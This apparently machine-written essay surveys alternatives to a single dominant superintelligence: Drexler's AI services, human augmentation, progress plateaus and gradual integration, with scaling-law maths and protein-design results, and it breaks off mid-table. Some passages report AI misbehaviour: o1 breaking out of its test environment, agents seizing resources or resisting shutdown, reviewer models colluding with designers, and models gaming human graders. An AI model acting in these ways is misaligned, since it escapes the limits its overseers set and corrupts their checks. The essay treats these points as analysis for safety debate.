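# Alternatives to Superintelligence: Specialised AI, Human Augmentation and Gradual Integration

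## What are the alternatives to superintelligence?

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Many forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) end with one superintelligent system, or one kind of system, that people can no longer match or overrule. The alternatives are futures in which this does not happen. AI might stay specialised, or its progress might level off. People might raise their own abilities enough to keep up. Or people and many AI systems might change together, slowly enough that no single system dominates.

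Engineers and philosophers have argued over versions of these ideas since about 1960. Most proponents hope to get much of what AI offers while keeping people in charge. Whether that hope is sound depends partly on facts about machines, brains and economies, and partly on whether superintelligence would be bad, which is disputed.

### The basic terms

Narrow AI performs well in one domain or a bounded set of tasks. The usual example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fold, which shows that a narrow system can be powerful. In 2023 DeepMind researchers published "Levels of AGI", a grid that grades systems by performance and range. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints the grid, with AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish in the "narrow" column's top performance class, above every human.

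General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) matches people across most cognitive tasks. For example, a general system could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and then learn an unfamiliar board game. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the DeepMind grid, on which a general system is "competent" once it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, and "expert" at the 90th. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel dislike the grid's two-column layout and would grade generality itself in five steps. They have a point, because two people who disagree about whether AI will "stay narrow" may disagree only about which step it will reach.

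An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. A coding agent given a bug report will look for the fault, rewrite the code, run the tests and try again if they fail. AlphaFold, by contrast, predicts a structure from the sequence a biologist submits, and the biologist decides what to do next. Agency is separate from generality, since a system could answer questions on every subject without taking any action itself.

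In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. The chess program Stockfish does not qualify, because it outperforms people only at chess. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not consider them intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His definition left open whether a superintelligence would be a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else.

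In the United States, "superintelligence" now also has an official use. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) notes that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still using the old term in December. The official term includes ordinary AI such as spam filters. This section uses the word in its older sense.

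An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in capability caused by AI improving AI. In Bostrom's example from Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), an easily modified "seed AI" builds a smarter version of itself, which then does the same. Each cycle runs faster than the last, and the process produces radical superintelligence within weeks or even hours.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would be a singleton, and a superintelligent machine might be one too. Bostrom (2005) argued in *What is a Singleton?* that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could stop arms races that rival states cannot. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too, because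 no neighbour remains to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

### From Licklider to Vinge

Human augmentation began as an engineering programme. In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding data, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures. Once he spent hours making six sets of speech measurements comparable, and then a few seconds seeing what they meant. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) therefore proposed that people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

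Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to be permanent. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and claimed only that people and computers would make the main advances together during a "fairly long interim". A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

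In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated a trained person and that person's tools, language and methods as a single system, and proposed to improve all of it at once. He described an architect at a three-foot screen who sketches a building into a hillside while a computer "clerk" calculates distances, excavations and the minutes on midsummer mornings when glare from a window will dazzle drivers. His strategy mattered more than the equipment. He wanted researchers to pursue the quickest gains first, then use their increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He suggested starting with computer programming, since better programmers could build better aids.

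If people are removed from that loop, the result is an intelligence explosion. The British statistician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), treats this passage as the basic statement of the argument. Good's paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

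The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, contrasted artificial intelligence with "intelligence amplification", by which he meant computer networks, interfaces and human-machine teams that raise what people can do. He guessed that amplification was the easier route to superhuman intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments to see what they could do together.

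Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was also the safer approach, but admitted he had not. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human one.

### The argument and its four premises

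The usual case for expecting one dominant superintelligence runs as follows:

1. AI becomes general.
2. General AI goes on to pass the human level by a wide margin.
3. People cannot keep up.
4. The lead concentrates in one system, or in the group that controls it.

If all four premises hold, a single system or group will be able to decide the future for everyone else. Good's reasoning covers only the second premise. Chalmers's more careful version also stops at machines far beyond human intelligence and does not cover who controls them, so the last two premises need separate support.

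The argument that AI will become general is largely about competition. Vinge held that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that banning it by law only ensures that someone else gets it first. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, replies that this advantage does not require a general system. In his model of comprehensive AI services, many bounded services together supply general capability. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), thinks people could build AGI but should choose not to. He instead wants "Tool AI", which may combine narrow systems with general-purpose ones of roughly human ability, provided that people keep guaranteed control.

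Some people doubt that AI will advance from human level to far beyond it because they expect a plateau, a lasting slowdown in the growth of AI capabilities. The best-known recent proponent is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that ever larger language models will run into limits. He objects to the method and does not claim that machines could never surpass people, so the plateau he expects could end if someone finds a better method.

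People seem unable to keep up with AI because machines, unlike brains, can be run faster or in more copies. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2021) adds in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that once AI surpasses people in most of the skills a task needs, the human in any human-AI team becomes the bottleneck, and AI-only rivals may outcompete the team. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly in the hope of avoiding this by connecting brains to AI so closely that the AI's thoughts feel like one's own.

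The concentration of power depends less on how far AI advances than on whether its progress is steady or accelerates sharply. Bostrom argued in 2005 that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, and he later called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Toby Ord argues, as summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a laboratory that starts one year behind stays about one year behind while progress is steady. If progress accelerates sharply, the first laboratory to set off self-improvement could find itself many effective years ahead. People who expect gradual change deny that such an acceleration will happen. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that gains from AI will spread across many firms, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy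 over decades, as electricity did.

| Alternative | Premise denied | Mechanism | Main proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI | 1. AI becomes general | Bounded services and tools do the work, and people set the goals | Drexler, Aguirre |
| Plateau | 2. AI far surpasses people | Limits on data, hardware, methods or money stall progress | Marcus |
| Human augmentation | 3. People cannot keep up | Software, implants or biology raise human ability | Licklider, Engelbart, Musk |
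| Gradual integration | 4. The lead concentrates | AI spreads slowly through many hands while institutions adapt | Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor |

Rejecting any one premise blocks the conclusion, but the resulting futures are very different. A plateau means no superintelligence, while gradual integration may involve plenty of it, held by several competing owners. Augmentation offers a way to keep people from being left behind, but if it worked well enough, it would itself produce superintelligence on Bostrom's definition, which applies whether the intellect runs on silicon or brain tissue. Vinge likewise listed amplification among the routes to superhuman intelligence.

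### How the alternatives combine and collide

A plateau or a halt in AI development could allow time for human augmentation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, want a worldwide ban of unlimited duration on advanced AI, though they do not seem to want it to last for ever. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads them as favouring superintelligence after a very long delay, with a team of genetically engineered geniuses to steer the transition. The plan needs both the ban and the geniuses, because they would grow up too late if the ban failed, and the ban would only postpone the problem without them.

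Other pairings conflict. Augmentation through implants requires a far better understanding of the brain, and that knowledge may also help people build AI. Good believed that designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to know more about the brain or about human thought. Bostrom's 1997 forecast relied on the same route, in which researchers would find the brain's learning rules and initial wiring, then add enough hardware to reach human-level AI. Developers built the language models of the 2020s without first decoding the brain, so the danger is probably smaller than it looked then, though it remains. niplav suggests an offsetting benefit, which is that neuroscience might also help people interpret artificial neural networks. Augmentation can also undercut gradual integration, because if only a few people can have it, they become Vinge's elite and the lead is concentrated among them.

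### Possible, likely, desirable

Whether one of these futures is possible, whether it is likely and whether it would be good are separate questions, and evidence on one does little to settle the others. A future is possible if some mechanism could bring it about, and likely if that mechanism will probably prevail over competing ones. A working brain implant, for example, shows that some augmentation is possible, but not that augmented people will keep pace with AI or that anyone should want them to.

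Vinge considered separately whether a plateau was possible, likely and good. He thought it was possible but unlikely. In his scenario, engineers fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance levels off in the early 2000s, and no machine ever "wakes up". He wrote that people would probably see the plateau as a golden age, and that "it would also be an end of progress".

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes two scenarios that begin with the same plateau. In both, up to the middle of 2027, training data runs short, investment dries up, and smaller, cheaper models spread. In "A bright winter", a last enormous training run disappoints, share prices collapse, and people get the time they need to adapt to useful, widely available tools. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival then releases a comparable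 model for anyone to download, a research collective strips out its safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms shops and town governments. The scenarios are fictional and don't establish how likely either outcome is, but they show that a slowdown in AI progress does not by itself determine whether life gets better.

Even a lasting plateau would be good news only to people who think superintelligence is dangerous. Others would regret losing its potential benefits, which Bostrom says include cures for all diseases, therapies that restore old people to youthful health, and help with avoiding wars and countering engineered pathogens. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that forgoing superintelligence means people will keep dying like this. He thinks the right comparison is with a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and a disease that will kill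 him without it.

He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 per cent a year, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

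This startling figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. A defender of specialised AI could also reply that tools like AlphaFold will deliver much of the medical progress without the risk. But these tools would have to extend life greatly to lower the limit by much. If they doubled the remaining 40 years to 80, it would fall only to 94 per cent.

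In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for haste "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, writes about his own chances of reaching 65 before an AI catastrophe kills him. Bostrom confines the calculation to the interests of people who already exist. If future generations also count, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of those now living, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could then be justified if it made extinction less likely.

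## Can specialised AI systems do the work of a general one?

Eric Drexler thinks specialised AI systems can do the work of a general one if there are enough of them and some of them build the others. He set out this model, called comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was arguing against the view, then common among safety researchers, that a superintelligence would be a single mind pursuing its own goals. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his later essays, describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as central to his thinking. Animals evolved to survive and to learn from their own experience, but a program needs neither trait to translate a contract.

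### How services add up to general capability

In Drexler's model, a service is an AI system that performs a bounded task, such as translation, with limited time and resources. Such a system can have broad knowledge without having broad aims. A superhuman translator of engineering manuals would need to know a great deal about engineering, but its job would still end when it had translated the manual.

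The model starts from the way companies already make AI and extends it:

1. Researchers choose a task, gather data, then train and test a system that performs it. The result is a new service.
2. Research and development also consists of tasks, such as writing code, generating training data and checking results. Some of the new services take over parts of this work.
3. With that help, researchers build the next services faster, and some of those automate still more of the research.
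4. Eventually the collection includes services that develop new services. Anyone who needs a task done that no existing service can do asks for a new one.

At that point, Drexler argues, the collection has general intelligence, even though no single member does. He also sketches how a request might reach the right service. Software would represent tasks as points in a mathematical space, with similar tasks close together, and pass each request to the services that cover its region of the space.

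Drexler expects AI services to approach superintelligent performance on nearly all tasks, and he thinks automated research is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. But he denies that an explosion requires an AI that rewrites itself, like Bostrom's "seed AI", a single program that keeps getting smarter. Drexler instead describes a research industry that keeps getting faster, while the programs it produces need not change after release.

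AI services also do not need to learn as efficiently as people do. They can outperform people by specialising, using more hardware and pooling experience, as self-driving cars do when a whole fleet learns from one car's mistake.

Drexler's collection of AI services might not count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, which excludes the scientific community, because the collection resembles a scientific community more than a single scientist. This matters for control, because services without a shared goal have no shared plan for resisting their users.

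### A drug designed by services

Suppose a company wants a drug for an inflammatory disease. A search service reads the literature and returns a ranked list of proteins that a drug might block, with the evidence for each. People choose one. A modelling service predicts the protein's shape, and a design service proposes several thousand small molecules that might stick to it. A testing service discards those that look toxic or unstable and sends the best hundred to a laboratory. A review service built by a different team looks for errors in the results and for dangers that the design brief left out. People read the review and decide whether to begin trials in patients.

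None of these services has the goal of curing the disease. The modelling service receives a sequence, returns a shape and stops. If every candidate fails, people decide whether to spend more money. A single agent told to "find a drug for this disease" would make such decisions itself and would have a reason to seek a larger budget and more laboratory time.

Drexler argues that engineers would divide the work roughly this way even if they were not concerned with safety, because large design problems naturally break down into distinct tasks. He also thinks human oversight adds value, because a client commissioning a building wants to see several designs before choosing one, and so does a drug company. The review stage depends on the reviewer not colluding with the designer. Drexler thinks developers can ensure this by using varied critics that keep no memory of earlier rounds.

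### Is specialisation cheaper and safer?

A small system built for one task usually costs less to run than a large general one. But training a separate model for every task means paying for data, experiments and staff each time, while the developer of a general model pays once and spreads the cost over every use. It may therefore be cheapest to train a general model and then adapt it to each task. A small model can also coordinate other models and tools, and the start-up Noeri reports that this arrangement can outperform the leading large models.

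The reliability argument for specialised services is weaker than it looks, because errors accumulate when services are chained together. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and any failure ruins the result, the chain succeeds only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). At 95 per cent per step, the figure is 8 per cent. Errors accumulate in the same way when a single agent takes 50 steps, so this is no reason to prefer one. Separate services add a natural place to check the work after each step. At 99 per cent per step, a reviewer that corrects nine out of ten errors raises the chain's success rate from 61 to about 95 per cent.

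Bounded tasks are also easier to test. Biologists can compare a predicted protein shape with one they have measured, but nobody has an equivalent test for running a company well. Testing each part separately, however, doesn't show how the parts will work together. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that navigation apps may give each driver a good route and still make traffic worse when thousands follow the advice.

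Bounded goals matter most for safety. The standard worry about a superintelligent agent is that almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. A system whose task ends in an hour gains nothing from seizing power if the benefits would only come next year. If developers also penalise computing time, acquiring more of it lowers the system's score.

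This argument assumes that training produces the goals developers intend. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes this, arguing that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, even if people want docile tools. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a test that was not working. o1's task was short and bounded, but the model still used means that nobody had planned for. A deadline limits how far ahead a system has reason to plan, but not the methods it uses.

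Services that stay within their bounds can still do harm. A service that designs medicines on request could probably design poisons too. Drexler devotes a chapter to such risks, including services that strengthen malicious users, services that people find addictive, and services that make it easier to build the dangerous agents he hopes to avoid. In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, Alexander (2019) accepts that services could be safer and easier to control than agents, but remains concerned about misuse. Specialisation mainly reduces the risk that AI will act against everyone's wishes, and does much less to stop people from using AI to do something terrible.

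### Why tools tend to become agents

Branwen's essay is the best-known argument that a world of tools will not last. It argues against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky pointed out that once software has worked out which action would best serve some purpose, it can either display the answer, as a tool does, or carry out the action, as an agent does. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate working out an action from carrying it out, so general AI could run in "tool mode" too.

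Branwen replies that agents will beat tools economically. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, even an infinitely fast machine can make the job at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose human supervisor causes half the delay in each decision can at best double its speed, while a rival without a supervisor has no such limit. Customers also tend to want results more than advice, just as most people who ask for directions would rather be taken to their destination.

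Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. It can ask for the examples it finds most confusing, spend longer on hard problems and try things that nobody has tried before. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It went from professional to superhuman level only after it began playing against itself and reached positions that were not in the records. Similarly, recordings of random robot arm movements will contain almost no successful grips, so a system that only studies them has almost nothing to imitate, while one that controls the arm can test its best guess, see how it fails and try a better one.

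He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes the agent has had enough training to learn when acting does not help, and it does not account for the harm an agent could do by acting badly.

Much of this is compatible with Drexler's model, because his services can themselves be agents. AlphaGo can choose any legal move, but its task still ends with the game. A system can also choose which images to study or how long to think about a question without having goals in the wider world. Branwen's argument about intelligence therefore shows that good services will often be agents, but not that they will need open-ended goals.

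The economic argument is harder to answer. Drexler argues that basic AI research can run quickly with people guiding and monitoring it rather than taking part in every step, and that people can look more closely at products that act on the world. He also holds that competition gives companies little incentive to hand their strategic decisions to AI.

Amdahl's law supports Drexler's position while most of the work is slow, but weakens it as AI services speed that work up. In a drug project that takes 100 weeks, people might spend one week deciding what to do. Removing them would save 1 per cent of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. If services later cut the other 99 weeks to one, the same deliberation takes up half the project, and a rival that skips it will finish twice as fast. Drexler's position is therefore strongest where something other than human judgement stays slow, as in drug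 trials, which have to wait for patients to respond, and weaker in share trading, where there is almost nothing else to wait for.

Some critics of Branwen argue instead that most of AI's capability comes from large models that learn to predict fixed collections of data, with only a small agentic component added. That was a fair description of the chatbots of early 2023. It has become less accurate since developers began to give models long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens those that succeed. This change supports Branwen's essay, first published in 2016, on this point.

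### The record since 2019

Another objection is that one integrated system will outperform an assembly of parts, whether or not it is an agent. An assembly loses information each time one part passes only its finished result to the next. For example, a system that turns speech into text, translates the text and reads it aloud loses the speaker's tone of voice at the first step. A system trained on the whole task can learn to keep it. In a January 2019 review of Drexler's report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the model largely plausible for the near term but expected more integrated systems to become competitive later. Structure that engineers build in by hand helps when data and computing power are scarce, but often limits performance when they are plentiful.

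OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Within a few years, single language models could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, all of which had been separate research fields with their own systems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post from 2023, agrees with much of the report but argues that it neglected foundation models, the large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The post's author had expected, after reading the report, that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. A commenter on the post went further and argued that AI was moving towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

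Drexler reviewed his own report in the same year. He thought its abstract model of how people develop and organise AI fitted reality quite well, but he had not anticipated anything like language models. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology was now providing many of them. He had also argued that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, and he now thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened that argument. General agents looked easier to build than he had supposed, and although he still saw little value in them compared with services, he expected developers to build them anyway.

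He did draw one encouraging lesson, that generality makes specialisation easier. A developer can turn a general model into a legal assistant or a coding assistant with some extra training, or just written instructions. Drexler went further in "Orchestrating Intelligence", a June 2025 essay in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, suggesting that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. On this view, a general model may coordinate the work and pass parts of it to other systems, much as a general practitioner refers patients to a cardiologist.

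Companies' current use of AI agents gives him some support. Personal Learnings, an annotated reading list, describes the coding company Cursor running hundreds of agents and the engineer Steve Yegge coordinating 20 to 30. Teams that succeeded at this scale independently arrived at similar designs, with simple agents under a more capable coordinator in a strict two-level hierarchy. But the same list cites a December 2025 study by Google and MIT researchers, who found that adding agents can make results worse because the effort of coordinating them grows faster than the capability they add. Dividing work among agents, as among people, is useful when the parts are fairly independent and handovers take little effort.

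So Drexler was largely wrong about how developers would create capability, but closer to right about how they would organise it. The mistake matters for safety because a general model assigned to translate may well be able to plan a cyberattack, which a system that can only translate cannot do. Only the general model's training, its instructions and the limits on its access would prevent it. Copies of the same model are also likely to share blind spots, so a reviewer and a designer built on one model are less independent than they appear. Drexler himself found language models far from reassuring on this point, because they can readily play the part of a dangerous agent if someone prompts them to.

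### General models in protein design

Protein design is a good test of whether general AI can replace specialised AI, because specialised systems have done so well there. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes OpenAI's first approach, a specialised model called GPT-4b micro that it trained on proteins together with information about their evolution and function. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code.

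In one case the task was to design a small protein that would bind to part of the receptor for interleukin-7, an immune signal. The model first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, reports the results of the laboratory tests, which OpenAI ran with the protein company Onava:

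| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The task in the first row is the hardest, since the other two started from proteins that already worked. For that task, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The result therefore shows a general model taking over one part of the specialised models' work, but not how well it would have done alone.

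凤凰网 compares OpenAI's 10.9 per cent with the 19 per cent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes. The comparison is rough, because hit rates depend heavily on the choice of target and on what counts as binding. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* put the typical rate in current design campaigns at 10 to 15 per cent, which would make OpenAI's result ordinary. Anthropic's own general models did better, producing working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with 22 to 35 per cent of their designs binding, depending on the set-up. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

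Specialised training still helps on some tasks, though the margin can be small. On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, OpenAI's life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1 per cent in April 2026, against 73.2 for the company's general model GPT-5.4. In protein design, general models may soon be ahead. On MotifBench, a computer test in which a model must build a protein around a given structural feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below the specialised program RFdiffusion, but a newer, unreleased OpenAI model did better, with 43.7 per cent of its designs meeting the standard, against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed that lead in the laboratory. If it holds up, biologists will have less need for a separate design program, but they will still want a separate reviewer, because a model that checks its own designs is likely to miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to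 make.

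## Is AI progress levelling off?

AI capabilities were still rising in December 2026, and the best outside evidence from a leading developer suggests that they were rising faster than a year earlier. Yet models that help to settle famous mathematical problems still miscount coffee mugs in a picture. Someone who thinks progress is levelling off may mean any of three things:

- Capabilities have stopped rising across the board, or soon will.
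- Capabilities keep rising only where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.
- Capabilities keep rising, but models still fail too often for people to leave them alone with the work.

If all AI progress halted, superintelligence would be ruled out for as long as the halt lasted. If AI kept improving only at tasks whose results can be checked, the result might be a superhuman mathematician with poor judgement. That would fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which also requires general wisdom and social skills. If AI remained unreliable, people would still be employed to check its work until somebody fixed the problem.

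### Diminishing returns from scale

The oldest argument for a plateau is that scale gets expensive. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

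*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

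The compute needed for training grows roughly in proportion to *N* × *D*, so a laboratory with ten times as much compute does best to make both the model and the dataset about three times bigger. Each penalty then shrinks by about 30 per cent. (The reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −ab/(a + b) ≈ −0.154, and 10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70.) The next tenfold increase removes only about 30 per cent of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, and cutting it by nine-tenths takes about 3 million times.

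Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by building Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, and training it on four times as much text with the same compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. So some of the gains that seemed to require more compute could be achieved by using the same amount better.

The formula predicts that improvement will keep slowing but never stop. It does not directly predict what a model can do.

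### From loss to abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every collection in The Pile, a standard set of test texts, but did worse on four of the 57 subjects in an exam, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Small improvements in accuracy can matter a lot on long tasks, where errors accumulate. If one mistake ruins a 100-step job, halving the error rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent per step raises the success rate from 37 to 61 per cent. Steadily diminishing gains in accuracy can therefore still greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

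Developers have found other ways to use compute since 2022. Reinforcement learning lets a model go beyond imitating text. Longer reasoning lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more compute per question but no new training.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the extra reasoning helps. Its simple questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model masters a group only if it answers every variant correctly on all four attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon mastered 55 per cent of the mathematical and algorithmic groups at low reasoning effort and 97.5 per cent at high effort. On questions about pictures, the same change raised its score only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent.

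Part of the recent pace of AI progress may come from a one-time shift in how laboratories divide their computing. A laboratory can raise reinforcement learning from a tiny share of its computing to half only once. After that, faster progress requires more total computing or better methods.

### What might stop it

The most obvious limits are compute and the electricity to run it. At constant prices, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run would need to spend $1 trillion after three more tenfold increases in compute. Cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce that bill, but no company's spending can grow tenfold many more times. Investors have funded the growth so far. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

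Training data could run short even if money did not. The 2022 formula puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.94. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have a loss of about 1.85, because the penalty for limited data would remain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate, in one of their projections, that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 292 trillion tokens, some 200 times what Chinchilla had. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage where models can generate their own practice, as AlphaGo did by playing itself. It helps less in fields such as diplomacy, where practice games are a poor substitute for real negotiations.

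Other sceptics think the design itself is wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence, because text carries too little information about the physical world. He favours systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. Gary Marcus argues that language models pick up statistical patterns and become unreliable when a problem differs from familiar examples, and he wants to combine them with explicit rules. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. By that standard, a model that needs a million examples to master a skill may not be very intelligent, even if it is very skilled.

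Each of these arguments has some merit. Kelly and colleagues found that about three-quarters of wrong answers on their exam came from misreading pictures, which fits LeCun's complaint. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, models missed a changed detail and so solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, which fits Marcus's. But these arguments give no reason to expect progress to stop at any particular level. A system that learns inefficiently can still become dangerous or useful if its developers can afford enough examples.

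Learning after deployment is a more practical problem. An employee can remember a mistake for years, but a language model's parameters usually stay fixed between training runs, so it relies on notes, stored documents and whatever fits in its context window. Better notes help, and a company can train a new version on what went wrong with the last one. These methods may be enough for many jobs, but they are a clumsy way to acquire the knowledge people gain from working with the same colleagues for years.

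The limit on AI progress with the most direct evidence is the difficulty of training models on work that nobody can grade quickly. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A program can check a proof or run code in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. Human graders can supply a signal, but they are slow, and a model may learn to get higher ratings from them without doing better work.

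### If AI does the research

How much all these obstacles slow progress depends partly on whether AI can do the research needed to overcome them. Suppose AI systems working as researchers discover a better algorithm. The same chips can then run more of these systems, or better ones, to look for the next improvement. But the easy discoveries have already been made, so the next one takes more work. Progress speeds up if the extra research effort outweighs the extra difficulty, and slows down if it does not.

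In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) ask whether each gain in research ability yields a more than proportional gain in progress. Economists express this with *r*, the "returns to research", which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, expresses it as *r* = λ/β, where λ measures the extent to which extra effort speeds up discovery and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder.

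In a simple model, AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. What happens next depends on *r*:

| Returns to research | Time for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 months | Progress slows, even with all research automated |
| *r* = 1 | 12, 12, 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
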